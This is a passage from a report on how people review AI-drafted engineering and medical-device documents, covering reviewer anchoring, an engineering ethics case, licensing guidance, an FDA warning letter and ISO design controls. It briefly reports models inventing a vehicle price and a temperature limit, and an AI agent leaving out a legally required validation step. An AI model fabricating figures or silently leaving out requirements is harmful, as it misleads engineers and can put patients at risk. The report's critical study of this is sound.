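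If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, Farrag's figures imply about 5 false alarms and 9 fixes that pass the tests. Developers in the earlier experiment found half of the planted faults. The two results aren't directly comparable because the programs and faults differed, but a team with access to a current model should probably use it for this kind of work.

Larger software projects are harder to review. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested review systems on known defects from real projects, and the best caught only about a third. A system's comments could also mislead developers about its quality, because useful comments don't show how many defects it missed. For one commercial tool, 78% of the comments were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects.

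Models can also do checks that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of research papers. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the code behind a paper and found faults in it, which one said a human reviewer wouldn't have done. Some used another AI tool to check the AI's criticism. This may be sensible when the code is long, but it makes the human judgment depend partly on a second model.

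Adding a person doesn't always make the result more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who chose between two possible answers with a model's help were more accurate than the model alone. For a task like this, a company would need a better reason to keep the reviewer than the hope of catching more errors. In design, one reason is that the reviewer may have information that the model lacks, such as how far a pump's tubing stretches.

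### Why reviewers miss errors

The code review experiment provides the clearest evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. Developers who worked by hand commented on a total of 484 different lines of code, while those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on only 371, even though they reported more issues. They kept 89% of GPT-4's points and mostly looked at the parts of the code its reviews discussed. An engineer who starts from a model's list of failure modes may likewise check each entry carefully without thinking of failure modes missing from the list.

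The average review also grew from 16 to 28 sentences with GPT-4's help, without covering more code. In a list of 190 failure modes, reading such extra text can use up time the reviewer needs for finding omissions.

The evidence on fluent wording is less precise. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that checking answers was a heavy burden, and that fluent text and citations strongly influence how people judge an answer and can hide factual errors. For example, users rated the radiotherapy chatbot highly although its citations were unreliable.

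Reviewers who rely on a model might also get less practice. Broccia and colleagues report that students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12% between sessions, while those who started with it improved by 6 or 7%. They take this to suggest that early use slows learning. But the first group gained ChatGPT in the second session and the other group lost it, so each change reflects both practice and the effect of the tool. If these were raw changes in score, they would suggest that ChatGPT helped slightly, because the group that gained it improved more. The figures come from a statistical model, but no model can fully separate the two effects with only two groups and two sessions. A fairer test would have everyone work without ChatGPT in the second session.

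Reviewers may also assume that someone else has checked. The radiotherapy experts ranked a bypassed quality check as their software's biggest risk for this reason, but they based the ranking on judgment, not measurement. None of the experiments above tested whether reviewers do this, for example by telling half of them that a colleague would check the draft after them.

People's tendency to rely too much on automated output varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that this tendency was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found a strong effect used paid online workers, who had little reason to be careful.

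Most of the software engineers surveyed in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) rejected the idea of deploying AI-written code without review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that people spent more time on code labelled as AI-generated than on other code. By design, the study did not measure how many faults the reviewers found. In a separate experiment, the developers who spent longer with GPT-4's reviews found no more of the planted faults.

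### Remedies that researchers have tested

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers review the code by hand before reading the AI's review. They didn't test this order, but other papers offer some support for it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it. The experts in *EduPanel* also rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, although there was no comparison group. For a design team, this order would mean writing a short list of hazards before opening the model's list. This takes extra time, but the team can then use its own list to find omissions in the model's.

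Explanations are less promising. In the bracket experiment, showing a similar design to explain each suggestion made no measurable difference. Earlier studies summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase overreliance. Explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task, so a link to the exact sentence in an interview should help more than a paragraph of reasoning.

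Prompts that make people stop and think can help them catch errors, depending on the wording. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave people AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. People prompted about the plan's assumptions missed the fewest errors, while those asked "what if" questions missed the most. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the task was writing, not engineering.

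Another option is to show people both sides. In the *Confirmation bias* study, the model's guess had less influence on participants who also saw the model's arguments for each of the two answers. Someone who started at 50% would have moved to about 74% confidence in the guess, compared with 83% without the arguments. Participants who saw the arguments were also more accurate when the guess was wrong. Before deciding whether to delete a failure mode, a team could ask a model for the best case for and against deleting it.

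Planted errors have proved useful for measuring how much reviewers catch. None of these studies tested whether planting them regularly keeps reviewers alert, so that benefit is still a guess. A team that tries it also has to remove every planted error before the draft enters the design record.

A second reviewer should, in theory, catch some of the errors the first one misses. If each independently catches 44% of the errors, together they catch 1 − 0.56² = 69%. The gain would be smaller if both overlook the same errors, which may happen when they start from the same model's list.

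The available tests used models as the second reviewer. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, planted 24 defects in eight pieces of code. One AI review found 14. A second review raised the total to 18 when the second reviewer saw the first one's list and to 22 when it didn't. This fits the idea that seeing the first list narrows the second reviewer's search. But with only eight pieces of code, neither the gain from a second review nor the benefit of hiding the list was statistically significant after correction.

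*Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared a model reviewing work in a fresh session with a model reviewing it in the session that produced it. Detection rates differed by no more than six percentage points for any type of error. Both caught about half of the factual errors but fewer than a fifth of the errors that depended on context. A second pass by a model takes little effort and may be worth having, but a team would catch context errors better with a second person who knows the product and hasn't seen the first reviewer's list.

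## An engineering ethics board on thorough and cursory review

Experiments on how many errors reviewers catch can't settle how much checking an engineer owes a client. The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US society for licensed engineers, considers such questions by applying the society's code of ethics. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* states that the board's opinions are not legal advice. In Case 24-2, NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the board judges a hypothetical engineer who uses AI to draft two documents for one client, then checks one thoroughly and skims the other.

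### Two documents for one client

Engineer A is a licensed environmental engineer with strong technical skills but less confidence as a writer. Client W wants a report on a groundwater contaminant and a design for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site that A has observed for over a year. Engineer B, the supervisor who used to review A's drafts, has just retired. A therefore enters the client's information into an AI program that drafts the report and an AI drafting tool that produces the plans. The drafting tool is new to the market, and A has never used it.

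| | Report | Design documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution | A first draft, after a few refining prompts | Basic layouts and technical specifications |
| A's review | Checked key facts against journal articles, searched for copied phrases, changed some wording | Skimmed the plans and adjusted some elements to suit the site |
| Client's reaction | Satisfactory, but seemed to have two authors | Misaligned dimensions, and missing safety features that local regulations require |
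| Board's conclusion | Partly ethical, partly unethical | Using the tool was acceptable, but A's misuse of it was unethical |

A did not tell the client about the AI in either case. The board's third conclusion is that A had no duty to do so unless the contract required it.

### The board's reasons

The board accepted that A was competent to do the work. It contrasted A with the engineer in an older case, who bought a CD-ROM advertised as making highway design as easy as clicking a mouse, then offered design services despite having no experience in the field. A had experience in the field but was unfamiliar with the drafting tool. About 35 years earlier, the board had said that engineers who use computer-aided drafting need the training to understand its limits. By that standard, relying on an unfamiliar tool was a fault in itself, though the board's conclusions don't mention it.

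The code also forbids engineers to sign documents not prepared under their direction and control. The board thought the report met this condition because A had reviewed it thoroughly, but it took the errors in the plans as a sign that A had not been diligent enough.

Errors alone are weak evidence of carelessness, since the code review experiment showed that careful reviewers miss some too. The case against A is stronger because the review was cursory, according to the stated facts, and because A could have found the missing safety features by comparing the plans with the local regulations.

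The report was also partly unethical because A had not asked permission to share the client's private information, and the board considered entering it into an open-source AI program "tantamount to" making it public. The board's view of open-source programs is too sweeping, because "open-source" describes the licence for a program's code, and an engineer can run such a program on a private computer without sending data to anyone. A closed commercial service may store what users type. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) has a better test, which is whether the engineer knows how the software uses and stores the client's data. A apparently didn't know this, and should have asked the client first.

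The report also lacked citations to technical sources, although the code requires engineers to give credit where it is due. A had already looked up journal articles to check the facts, so citing them would have taken little extra work.

### Engineers who only edit finished output

The board found that A had failed to maintain responsible charge of the design documents. Responsible charge is a licensed engineer's active direction of engineering work from conception to completion. Under the definition in NSPE's *Responsible Charge*, reviewing documents after they have been prepared is not enough if the engineer was not involved in developing them.

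Taken literally, this excludes an engineer who only edits finished model output, however carefully. Suppose a colleague asks a model for syringe selection criteria and gives the 25 lines to a licensed engineer, who merges the duplicates and deletes the weak ones. Every edit may be right, but the engineer didn't help decide what the model was told about the patients or which hazards it should consider. In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), the executive director of Florida's licensing board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm has produced.

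The definition also makes the board's view of the report harder to defend. A produced both documents in much the same way, by entering information, letting the AI write a draft and reviewing the result. The board accepted the report mainly because of the checks A made after the AI had drafted it. Equally thorough checks might have caught the errors in the plans, but they would still have been a review after preparation. The board seems to have let thorough review make up for a lack of involvement, which its definition doesn't allow.

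The two verdicts are easier to reconcile if they depend on who made the engineering decisions. Much of the report described known facts about a contaminant. The client found the section on the monitoring data less polished than the introduction, which suggests that A wrote that section without much help. Layouts and specifications are engineering decisions, and the tool made many of them. On this reading, an engineer can safely leave more of the drafting to a model when the draft contains few decisions. A list of selection criteria or risk scores contains many decisions, even though it may look like routine text.

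State rules also require more than editing. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* counts reviewing designs, correcting errors and changing documents as evidence of responsible charge, but it also lists choosing the method of work, setting quality controls and communicating with clients. North Carolina's rule covers work in progress as well as the final product, according to a summary in ethics slides from the state's transportation department (NCDOT, 2026). A model that returns a complete set of plans in one answer leaves no work in progress to review. An engineer can create intermediate work to review by dividing the task into steps, as in the prosthetic knee cover study, but this helps only if the engineer is prepared to reject an answer.

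The objection that the result matters more than the process is a good one for calculations but weaker for early design documents. If an engineer independently recalculates every dimension and checks every regulation, the client gets a sound design whoever drew it first. But a finished list of needs or hazards doesn't show which ones the model left out.

### The comparison with an intern

The board compares using AI to directing an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations, understand the results and only then accept them. This is good advice, but Engineer A followed little of it for the plans.

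The comparison works less well when the supervisor has to know what the intern can do. The Florida Administrative Code requires an engineer in responsible charge to have personal knowledge of the technical abilities of the people doing the work. A supervisor gains that knowledge over months, and an intern's abilities rarely change suddenly, but a new version of a model can have different weaknesses from the old one. GPT-5.5, for example, caught fewer faults in the space-station requirements than the older GPT-5. A would not have met Florida's requirement on the first day if the drafting tool had been a person.

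An intern without cost data would probably ask for it, whereas Claude invented a price for the Bulldog vehicle. A model also works too fast for a supervisor to follow, unlike an intern.

The law has traditionally assumed that engineers work closely with the people they supervise. Until May 2024, engineers in North Carolina could exercise responsible charge only over their own employees, according to *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* (Tripp, 2024).

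Many regulators compare AI to other software instead. The Texas board calls it a tool, and the Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993) has long made engineers responsible for the results of any software they use. The comparison establishes who is responsible but not how to check the output. A conventional structural analysis program normally gives the same answer for the same input, while a language model may not.

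An engineer can combine the two approaches by directing a model like an intern and testing it like software. PEGNL, which licenses engineers in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, asks them in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) to try a tool on problems with known answers, look for cases where it fails and document the results. It also expects more independent review of output from most language models, because nobody can inspect their internal logic.

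### Telling the client

The board's conclusion on disclosure conflicts with its discussion. In the discussion, the board writes that AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents, "warranting disclosure" under the part of the code that says engineers "shall" give credit, which makes it mandatory. Yet the board concludes that engineers have no professional or ethical obligation to disclose, because AI resembles other design software. It then advises them to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

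The board doesn't explain why it treats AI as a contributor in the discussion but as ordinary software in the conclusion. The magazine version, NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), has the same conflict. An engineer who wants to be safe should follow the discussion and tell the client about using AI, since doing so takes little effort.

A would have had to tell the client about using AI in this case anyway, because uploading the client's confidential data required permission, and A could hardly have asked for it without mentioning AI. An engineer who uses only public information, or runs the model on a private computer, might never need to ask for permission.

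Disclosure might have led the client to check the plans more closely, but it wouldn't have corrected them. This client found the errors without disclosure, but a less expert client might have built the design without the safety features.

ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 people, including engineering firm leaders, public clients, insurers and licensing officials. Most clients cared little whether a firm used AI as long as the work was good. But a couple of participants said some infrastructure owners were adding contract terms on AI, such as requirements to disclose its use or get approval for it. If these terms spread, the board's exception for contracts will cover more projects.

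### Records of inputs and outputs

In July 2025, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. The guidelines don't mention telling clients about AI, but they call for much more evidence of the engineer's involvement than Case 24-2 does. Under the guidelines, engineers should give the AI only data they have verified, and keep records of inputs, outputs, processing methods, assessments of the tool and validation procedures. These records have to support the engineer's claim to have been in responsible charge.

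Such records could help distinguish an engineer who directed the work from one who only edited it. For an infusion pump's failure modes, the file might contain the prompt, the documents supplied with it, the AI's draft list and the final list. The prompt would show whether the engineer had asked about blockages at low flow before seeing the draft. Comparing the two lists would show what changed, but not always why. If they are identical, the draft may have needed no changes, or the engineer may not have read it.

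The reasons for decisions are therefore the most useful part of the record. Participants in the ACEC study generally preferred documenting engineering judgment to documenting every interaction with AI. A firm can do both with little work if software saves prompts and answers automatically and engineers write down their reasons for important decisions, such as deleting a failure mode. The saved prompts may contain client data, so they need the same protection as the rest of the project files.

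The North Carolina guidelines also require engineers to be able to reproduce the output without AI. Nobody can reproduce a model's exact wording, so this is best read as requiring that the engineer be able to do the work and reach an equivalent result. That standard suits calculations, such as a pump's alarm delay, but not brainstorming. The radiotherapy team used models to look for risks it had not thought of, and would have had little reason to if it could have written all 190 failure modes itself. For a list like that, a better test is whether the engineer can justify each accepted item without relying on the model.

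### Newer guidance

Guidance from 2025 and 2026 consistently keeps responsibility with the engineer but differs on disclosure and records. In 2025, NCEES, the national council of US licensing boards, adopted a position statement calling for independent checks and clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed the statement on to licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that it was not part of Idaho law. Cortis, Edman and colleagues wrote *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) for Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies.

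| Guidance | Must the engineer tell the client? | Records | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE, Case 24-2 | Only if the contract requires it | Technical citations | Ethics opinion |
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Advice based on existing rules |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Not mentioned | Inputs, outputs, methods, tool assessments and checks | Guidelines based on a binding rule |
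| NCEES | Not mentioned | Methods, data sources and assumptions | Position statement |
| PEGNL | Yes, if AI materially influences the work | Tool, version, role, sources and checks | Breaches can lead to discipline |
| Cortis and colleagues | Not mentioned | AI use, especially if it affects technical decisions | Advice |

Under PEGNL's guideline, Engineer A would have had to disclose the AI's role in both documents. In two of the guideline's examples of appropriate use, AI builds on human work by optimising a manual structural design or revising a preliminary report. Starting from human work avoids much of the problem with after-the-fact review, because the engineer has already made the first decisions.

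Cortis and colleagues match the amount of review to the risk. Tidied text needs a basic check, and a technical summary needs a competent engineer to compare it with known data or standards. Anything that influences design decisions or safety needs formal verification and validation, traceability to its sources and an independent review. A's plans belong in the last group. Most selection criteria and failure modes would too, even though a model produces them as easily as it tidies a paragraph.

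In May, Woolston (2026) reported in *NJ Panel Advances Bill Creating AI Rules For Licensed Pros* that a New Jersey legislative committee had advanced a bill for a model policy on licensed professionals' use of generative AI. The UK body for building services engineers published its own position on AI in November, according to Traviss (2026) in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*.

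### Engineers without a licence

Many of the people who design pumps and syringes are probably outside these rules. Design World reports that the great majority of practising US engineers have no licence, because state laws generally contain an "industrial exemption" for companies that make products. The California Business and Professions Code, for example, exempts manufacturers and their employees, including consultants and contract staff, for engineering work on the company's own products, except civil engineering. Engineer A, who serves an outside client and seals documents, is therefore not typical of product designers.

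NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* calls for ending these exemptions and licensing every engineer in responsible charge of work that could affect public safety. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, objected that licensing rules differ between states, so engineers might need several licences, which would add costs for them and their employers without further benefiting the public. This objection concerns the burden of licensing and gives unlicensed engineers no reason to check an AI draft less carefully.

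Severe penalties are rare even for licensed engineers. Florida renewed 41,603 licences in the year to June 2025, and the newsletter that carried Raybon's article lists two suspensions and no revocations for that year.

Ethical principles can cover more people than licences do. The UK's Engineering Council (2026) updated its joint statement of principles with the Royal Academy of Engineering in February and described ethical commitments as central for everyone who works in engineering. Most ethical codes don't have the force of law, so an unlicensed engineer who skims an AI-written hazard list for a pump may break no professional rule, although the manufacturer still has legal duties.

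## The FDA's warning letter on unreviewed AI documents and the rules for device design

Device manufacturers are legally required to review documents before staff rely on them, whether or not their engineers are licensed. In an April 2026 warning letter, the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for failing to review documents that AI had written. Because the company didn't make devices, the letter is only indirect guidance for people who design pumps and syringes. The device design rules don't mention AI, but they determine when an AI-drafted line becomes part of the official record and who must approve it.

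### AI-written procedures at a drug maker

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan, including one for shingles and one for genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected the site in October 2025, and the agency sent its warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April. The company had told the investigators that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. It had used AI to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which tell staff how to make and check each batch.

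The investigators also found that Purolea had sold its products without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what the specification calls for. The company replied that it hadn't known validation was legally required because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

The FDA objected that nobody had made sure the AI-drafted documents were accurate and met the manufacturing rules, not that AI had been used to draft them. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a drug maker's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect the drug. As an example of overreliance on AI, the agency gave the missing process validation, which broke a separate rule, 21 CFR 211.100.

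Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". That covers advice, such as a suggestion to skip a test, as well as documents.

Proofreading alone might not have revealed that process validation was missing, because a reviewer could read every page without finding a false statement. To notice the omission, the reviewer would have had to know the rule already or compare the documents with the regulation. Someone reviewing a hazard list could likewise check every entry and miss a hazard that was left out.

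### The letter's other findings

Most of the letter concerns violations unrelated to AI. The investigators saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas, and the loading dock door opened directly onto the manufacturing space. Purolea had released products without testing them for harmful microbes and had relied on suppliers' certificates instead of testing its ingredients properly. The FDA also considered the shingles and herpes products unapproved drugs.

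The FDA would have had ample grounds for a warning letter even if Purolea had written every document without AI. The case therefore doesn't show how the agency would treat a competent company whose only fault was failing to read one AI draft.

The letter doesn't quote any of the AI-written documents or identify a specific error in them. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, interviewed the attorney Kalie Richardson, who said the FDA objected because no one had reviewed the material and because it was "completely inaccurate". The letter supports her first point, but its text doesn't go as far as her second. By the FDA's reasoning, a flawless specification that nobody had checked would also have been a violation.

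Richardson also noticed that the FDA looked only at the AI's output, not its inputs. She recommended a closed system, in which the company knows the source material. Such a system would help a reviewer trace a statement to its source, but it wouldn't have revealed which rules Purolea had overlooked.

According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*, this was the first FDA warning letter about a company's use of AI as a compliance tool. Earlier letters involving AI were about whether an AI product was itself a medical device.

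### Why the letter guides device makers only by analogy

The letter applies drug law, and officials from the FDA's drug centre signed it. Device makers follow a different regulation, 21 CFR Part 820, which does not require a quality control unit in the drug-law sense and has no provision on clearing AI output. So the FDA couldn't cite a company that makes only pumps for violating the drug rule, 21 CFR 211.22(c).

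The letter may apply more directly to a syringe sold prefilled with a drug, because it is a combination product and its maker has to satisfy both drug and device requirements.

The rules for ordinary devices differ but have a similar effect. They require manufacturers to review and approve controlled documents before issuing them, whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft. A device maker that issued an AI-written specification that no one had read would probably break that rule.

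### The US device rule since February 2026

The FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) rewrote Part 820 and renamed it the Quality Management System Regulation, effective 2 February 2026. Most of the detailed requirements are now in ISO 13485:2016, an international standard that the regulation makes binding by reference. The standard covers a company's quality management system, which is the procedures, responsibilities and records it uses to control its work. The regulation specifies the 2016 edition, so a new edition would not become binding until the FDA amended the regulation.

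The FDA sorts devices into three classes, with class I the lowest risk. Under section 820.10(c) of eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), the design requirements apply to every class II and class III device and to a few in class I, including any automated with software. eCFR's *Requirements for a quality management system* had the same wording in October 2026. Infusion pumps and ordinary piston syringes are in class II, so their makers have to comply.

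A device is legally "adulterated" if its maker breaks any applicable requirement, even if the device itself works well.

The design requirements are in clause 7.3 of ISO 13485. The table summarises the main parts and applies them to a reusable syringe.

| Clause | The manufacturer must | Syringe example |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3.2 Planning | Define the stages, reviews and responsibilities | A plan that names who approves requirements |
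| 7.3.3 Inputs | Approve requirements that are complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate | "Dose error no more than 5%" |
| 7.3.4 Outputs | Approve drawings and specifications that meet the inputs | Barrel drawing with tolerances |
| 7.3.5 Review | Hold planned reviews with the functions concerned and other specialists | Meeting before the team orders moulds |
| 7.3.6 Verification | Show that outputs meet inputs | Measured doses from 30 syringes |
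| 7.3.7 Validation | Show that a representative product suits its intended use | Patients use production units at home |
| 7.3.8 Transfer | Make sure the factory can produce the design | Trial production run |
| 7.3.9 Changes | Assess and approve changes before making them | New supplier for the seal |
| 7.3.10 Files | Keep the design and development file | All of the above, or references to it |

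A reviewer applying the clause on inputs would catch some of the faults in Bulldog's requirements. "Adverse weather" is ambiguous, so nobody should approve it. But the invented limit of −20 °C is clear and easy to test. Its only fault is that nothing connects it to where the vehicle will operate, and a reviewer who checks it against the adjectives in the clause could easily approve it.

The new rule is also weaker than the old one on independent review. The old regulation required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. At an FDA town hall in January 2026, the agency's Tonya Wilbon was asked whether the new rule no longer requires an independent reviewer at each stage. She answered that ISO 13485 doesn't explicitly require one, although the FDA expects people who can provide "meaningful oversight" (transcript in FDA, *Quality Management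 System Regulation*, 2026). Reviewers who start from a model's list tend to stay close to it, so a device maker that uses AI would do well to keep the old practice.

### Risk analysis and ISO 14971

ISO 13485 requires risk management and refers to another standard, ISO 14971, for how to do it. The steps are identifying hazards, estimating and evaluating the risks, reducing them, judging what risk remains and watching for new information after the product goes on sale.

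US law doesn't require manufacturers to follow ISO 14971. Med Device Online's *Navigating The New Era Of Design Controls For SaMDs* says the FDA considers it a primary way to meet the risk requirements, but FDA officials said at the town hall that companies may use any suitable process. Most manufacturers will probably follow the standard anyway, because a company that uses its own method has to show that it works.

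The officials also said that the rule doesn't require any particular risk tool or a numerical description of risk. An FMEA with risk priority numbers (RPNs) is therefore optional, and generating a table of them with a model doesn't by itself fulfill a legal requirement.

ISO 13485 defines risk as the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The RPN measures something else. Its occurrence score usually refers to the failure, not the harm, and it multiplies in detectability as a separate factor. A team that starts from RPNs still has to estimate the probability of harm:

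Probability of harm = chance of the failure × chance that nobody stops it × chance that it then causes harm

Suppose a nurse accidentally presses a key twice in one of every 2,000 rate entries, the pump's confirmation screen stops 95% of these errors, and one in ten of the remaining overdoses harms the patient. The probability of harm is then 0.0005 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 2.5 per million entries. These figures are invented, and an AI model could invent them just as easily. In a real risk file, the 95% would have to come from a test with nurses, because if the screen stopped only half of the errors, the risk would be ten times as high.

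### Validating the tool that writes the draft

ISO 13485 also requires manufacturers to validate software they use in the quality management system, so validating the drafting tool is a separate task from validating the syringe. They must validate the software before first use and, where appropriate, after changes, with effort that matches the risk.

FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) explains how the agency suggests validating this software. It explicitly includes AI and machine learning tools. The guidance dates from 3 February 2026 and replaced a version from September 2025. Its recommendations aren't binding, but the duty to validate is.

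The company first has to define the software's intended use. A program can have several uses that need different amounts of testing. In one of the guidance's examples, a spreadsheet that only stores temperature readings needs little beyond a check of the supplier and the installation. If the company adds a formula that judges whether a process is working properly, it may need to validate that formula. By the same logic, a chatbot that tidies emails needs no validation, while one that drafts requirements for the design file probably does.

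The guidance leaves some doubt because none of its examples involves a model drafting design content. It also says that the validation requirement doesn't cover a debugging tool if a programmer uses it while writing quality software and then removes all trace of it. A company could argue that a brainstorming chatbot is similar, since an engineer edits the text before it enters the record, but that argument is weak if the model's words stay in the design file.

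The company then judges what could happen if the software fails. The FDA considers the process risk high if a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. Human review can lower this risk. In one example, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line, but a qualified person checks them before use, so the risk isn't high. If the software also does the checking, the risk is high.

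This example would overstate how well people catch errors in AI drafts. Someone who compares a delivery with an order will usually notice the wrong material, but the developers in the code review experiment found only half of the planted faults, and reviewers who check only the hazards a model lists will miss any it left out. A company should treat a tool that drafts hazard lists as high risk unless its staff also look for hazards independently.

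To test such a tool, the company could give it descriptions of past products and count how many of their known hazards it finds. To show with 95% confidence that the tool misses fewer than 5% of hazards, the company would need it to find 59 out of 59, because a tool that missed 5% would do that only about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If the tool missed one, the company would need 93 hazards in total. The calculation assumes that the hazards are independent and typical of future products, which is optimistic, and the test is of little use if the model's training data included the answers.

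Many tools would fail this test and still be useful. The company could define a narrower use, such as "suggests hazards to add to the team's own list". The company would then no longer rely on the model to be complete, and the test could focus on whether the suggestions are relevant and whether they mislead people.

The FDA recommends recording the intended use, the risk analysis, the tests, any problems, the conclusion, and who ran the tests and when. For a language model, it makes sense to also record the version, the standard prompt and the documents it can search, since a change to any of them can change the output. In the guidance's example of cloud software, the supplier reports each relevant update and the manufacturer decides what to retest. A company whose chatbot changes without notice could rerun a fixed set of test prompts at regular intervals.

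### The European equivalents

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation, 2017/745, requires a quality management system, risk management and technical documentation that explains the design. European versions of ISO 13485 and ISO 14971 are voluntary, but a company that follows them is presumed to meet the parts of the law they cover. One quality system can therefore serve both markets, as Med Device Online points out.

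In the EU, by contrast, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the manufacturer before it can sell most devices above the lowest risk class. The EU's device regulation has no specific rule on AI-drafted design documents.

### One criterion from the chat window to the design file

The following example is invented, but the rules in it are real. A company is considering a reusable syringe for patients who inject at home. An engineer asks an AI model for selection criteria, and one that it lists is "Easy to take apart for cleaning".

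The company is still doing research at this point. The design requirements don't apply to feasibility studies or proof of concept, so the chat is a working note that nobody has to approve. The FDA tells manufacturers to document where research ends and design begins.

The company then approves a design plan, and the engineer copies the line into a draft report on choosing a concept. Neither Part 820 nor ISO 13485 mentions selection criteria or Pugh charts, so the company's own procedures determine when the report becomes a controlled record. A sensible point is when the company gives it a document number and sends it out for approval. After that, staff can't change the criterion without issuing a new version and getting it approved.

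Before approving the criterion, a reviewer checks it against interviews with eight patients, including two with arthritis and one who lost a rubber seal down the sink. The reviewer changes it to "Easy for patients to clean and reassemble correctly", because a syringe that comes apart easily is no use if the patient reassembles it incorrectly. The report records the change, the reason and the supporting interviews, much like the source-linked items proposed for safety analysis.

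The team uses the criterion to choose a concept with three parts. The need behind the criterion then becomes two design inputs. The first is that a patient can clean and reassemble the syringe within five minutes without tools. The second is that the plunger must not lock into place without its seal. This input comes from the risk analysis, which now includes the lost seal as a failure mode.

ISO 13485 requires someone to approve these inputs but lets the company decide who. The plan names the lead engineer, a quality manager and a nurse who trains patients at home. None of them needs a licence or has to be in responsible charge in the professional sense, but the standard requires people whose work affects quality to be competent. For this criterion, the nurse is the most likely of the three to notice something missing from the model's output that the engineer also overlooked.

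Tests on 30 syringes without seals verify that the plunger never locks. In validation, patients use production units at home for two weeks, and one patient with arthritis takes nine minutes to reassemble the syringe. The engineers propose a wider grip. The clause on changes requires them to consider the effects of this change before making it, and they find that it would cover part of the dose scale. They move the scale and repeat the tests that the change affects.

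An inspector could follow the criterion through these records:

| Step | Evidence an inspector could request |
|---|---|
| End of research | The procedure or plan that shows when design began |
| Concept report | Its versions, approvals and reasons for changes |
| Design inputs | Who approved each one, when, and which need or risk it comes from |
| Design review | The participants, the date, the decisions and any actions |
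| Verification and validation | Methods, pass limits, results and the units tested |
| Wider grip | The assessment, the repeated tests and the approval |
| AI tool, if validation applies | Intended use, risk analysis, tests and version |

The original chat isn't in the table because no rule specifically requires the company to keep it. If the company relies on the chat as evidence, such as to explain why it rejected another criterion, it should keep the chat as a record. Another regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, generally applies to required electronic records and sets conditions for trusting them and their signatures. In the software guidance, the FDA says that Part 11 doesn't cover routine activity logs that a manufacturer doesn't need as evidence.

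The file's name has also changed. Med Device Online's article says that the term "medical device file" replaces all the old names for design and production files, but the FDA's inspection manual lists two separate files. The syringe's design history belongs in the design and development file, while the medical device file mainly describes the finished product and how to make it.

### What an inspector can object to

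Under that manual, FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), inspectors may look at design records only after the company has made the device or taken a step that shows it is developing one, such as applying to the FDA for marketing clearance or sending an ethics board its plans for a clinical study. By then, the engineer who wrote the prompt may have left the company, so the records have to make sense without the engineer's explanation.

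The manual also tells inspectors not to write observations about whether a particular design is adequate, safe or effective. They may object only to problems with the company's procedures or to staff not following them. An inspector could report that nobody approved the cleaning requirement, but not that the company chose the wrong syringe. Other FDA staff assess safety and effectiveness when a company applies to sell a device, but they don't normally redo the company's choice of concept.

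A careless review with all the required signatures could therefore pass an inspection. The approval page shows who signed and when, but not how long that person spent reviewing the list.

Since February 2026, FDA inspectors have been able to read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old regulation kept from them, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*. If an internal audit finds that engineers approve AI drafts without opening the sources, inspectors can see that finding and ask what the company did about it. The change could also make some auditors less candid. An ISO 13485 certificate doesn't exempt a company from inspection.

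### Where the rules are silent

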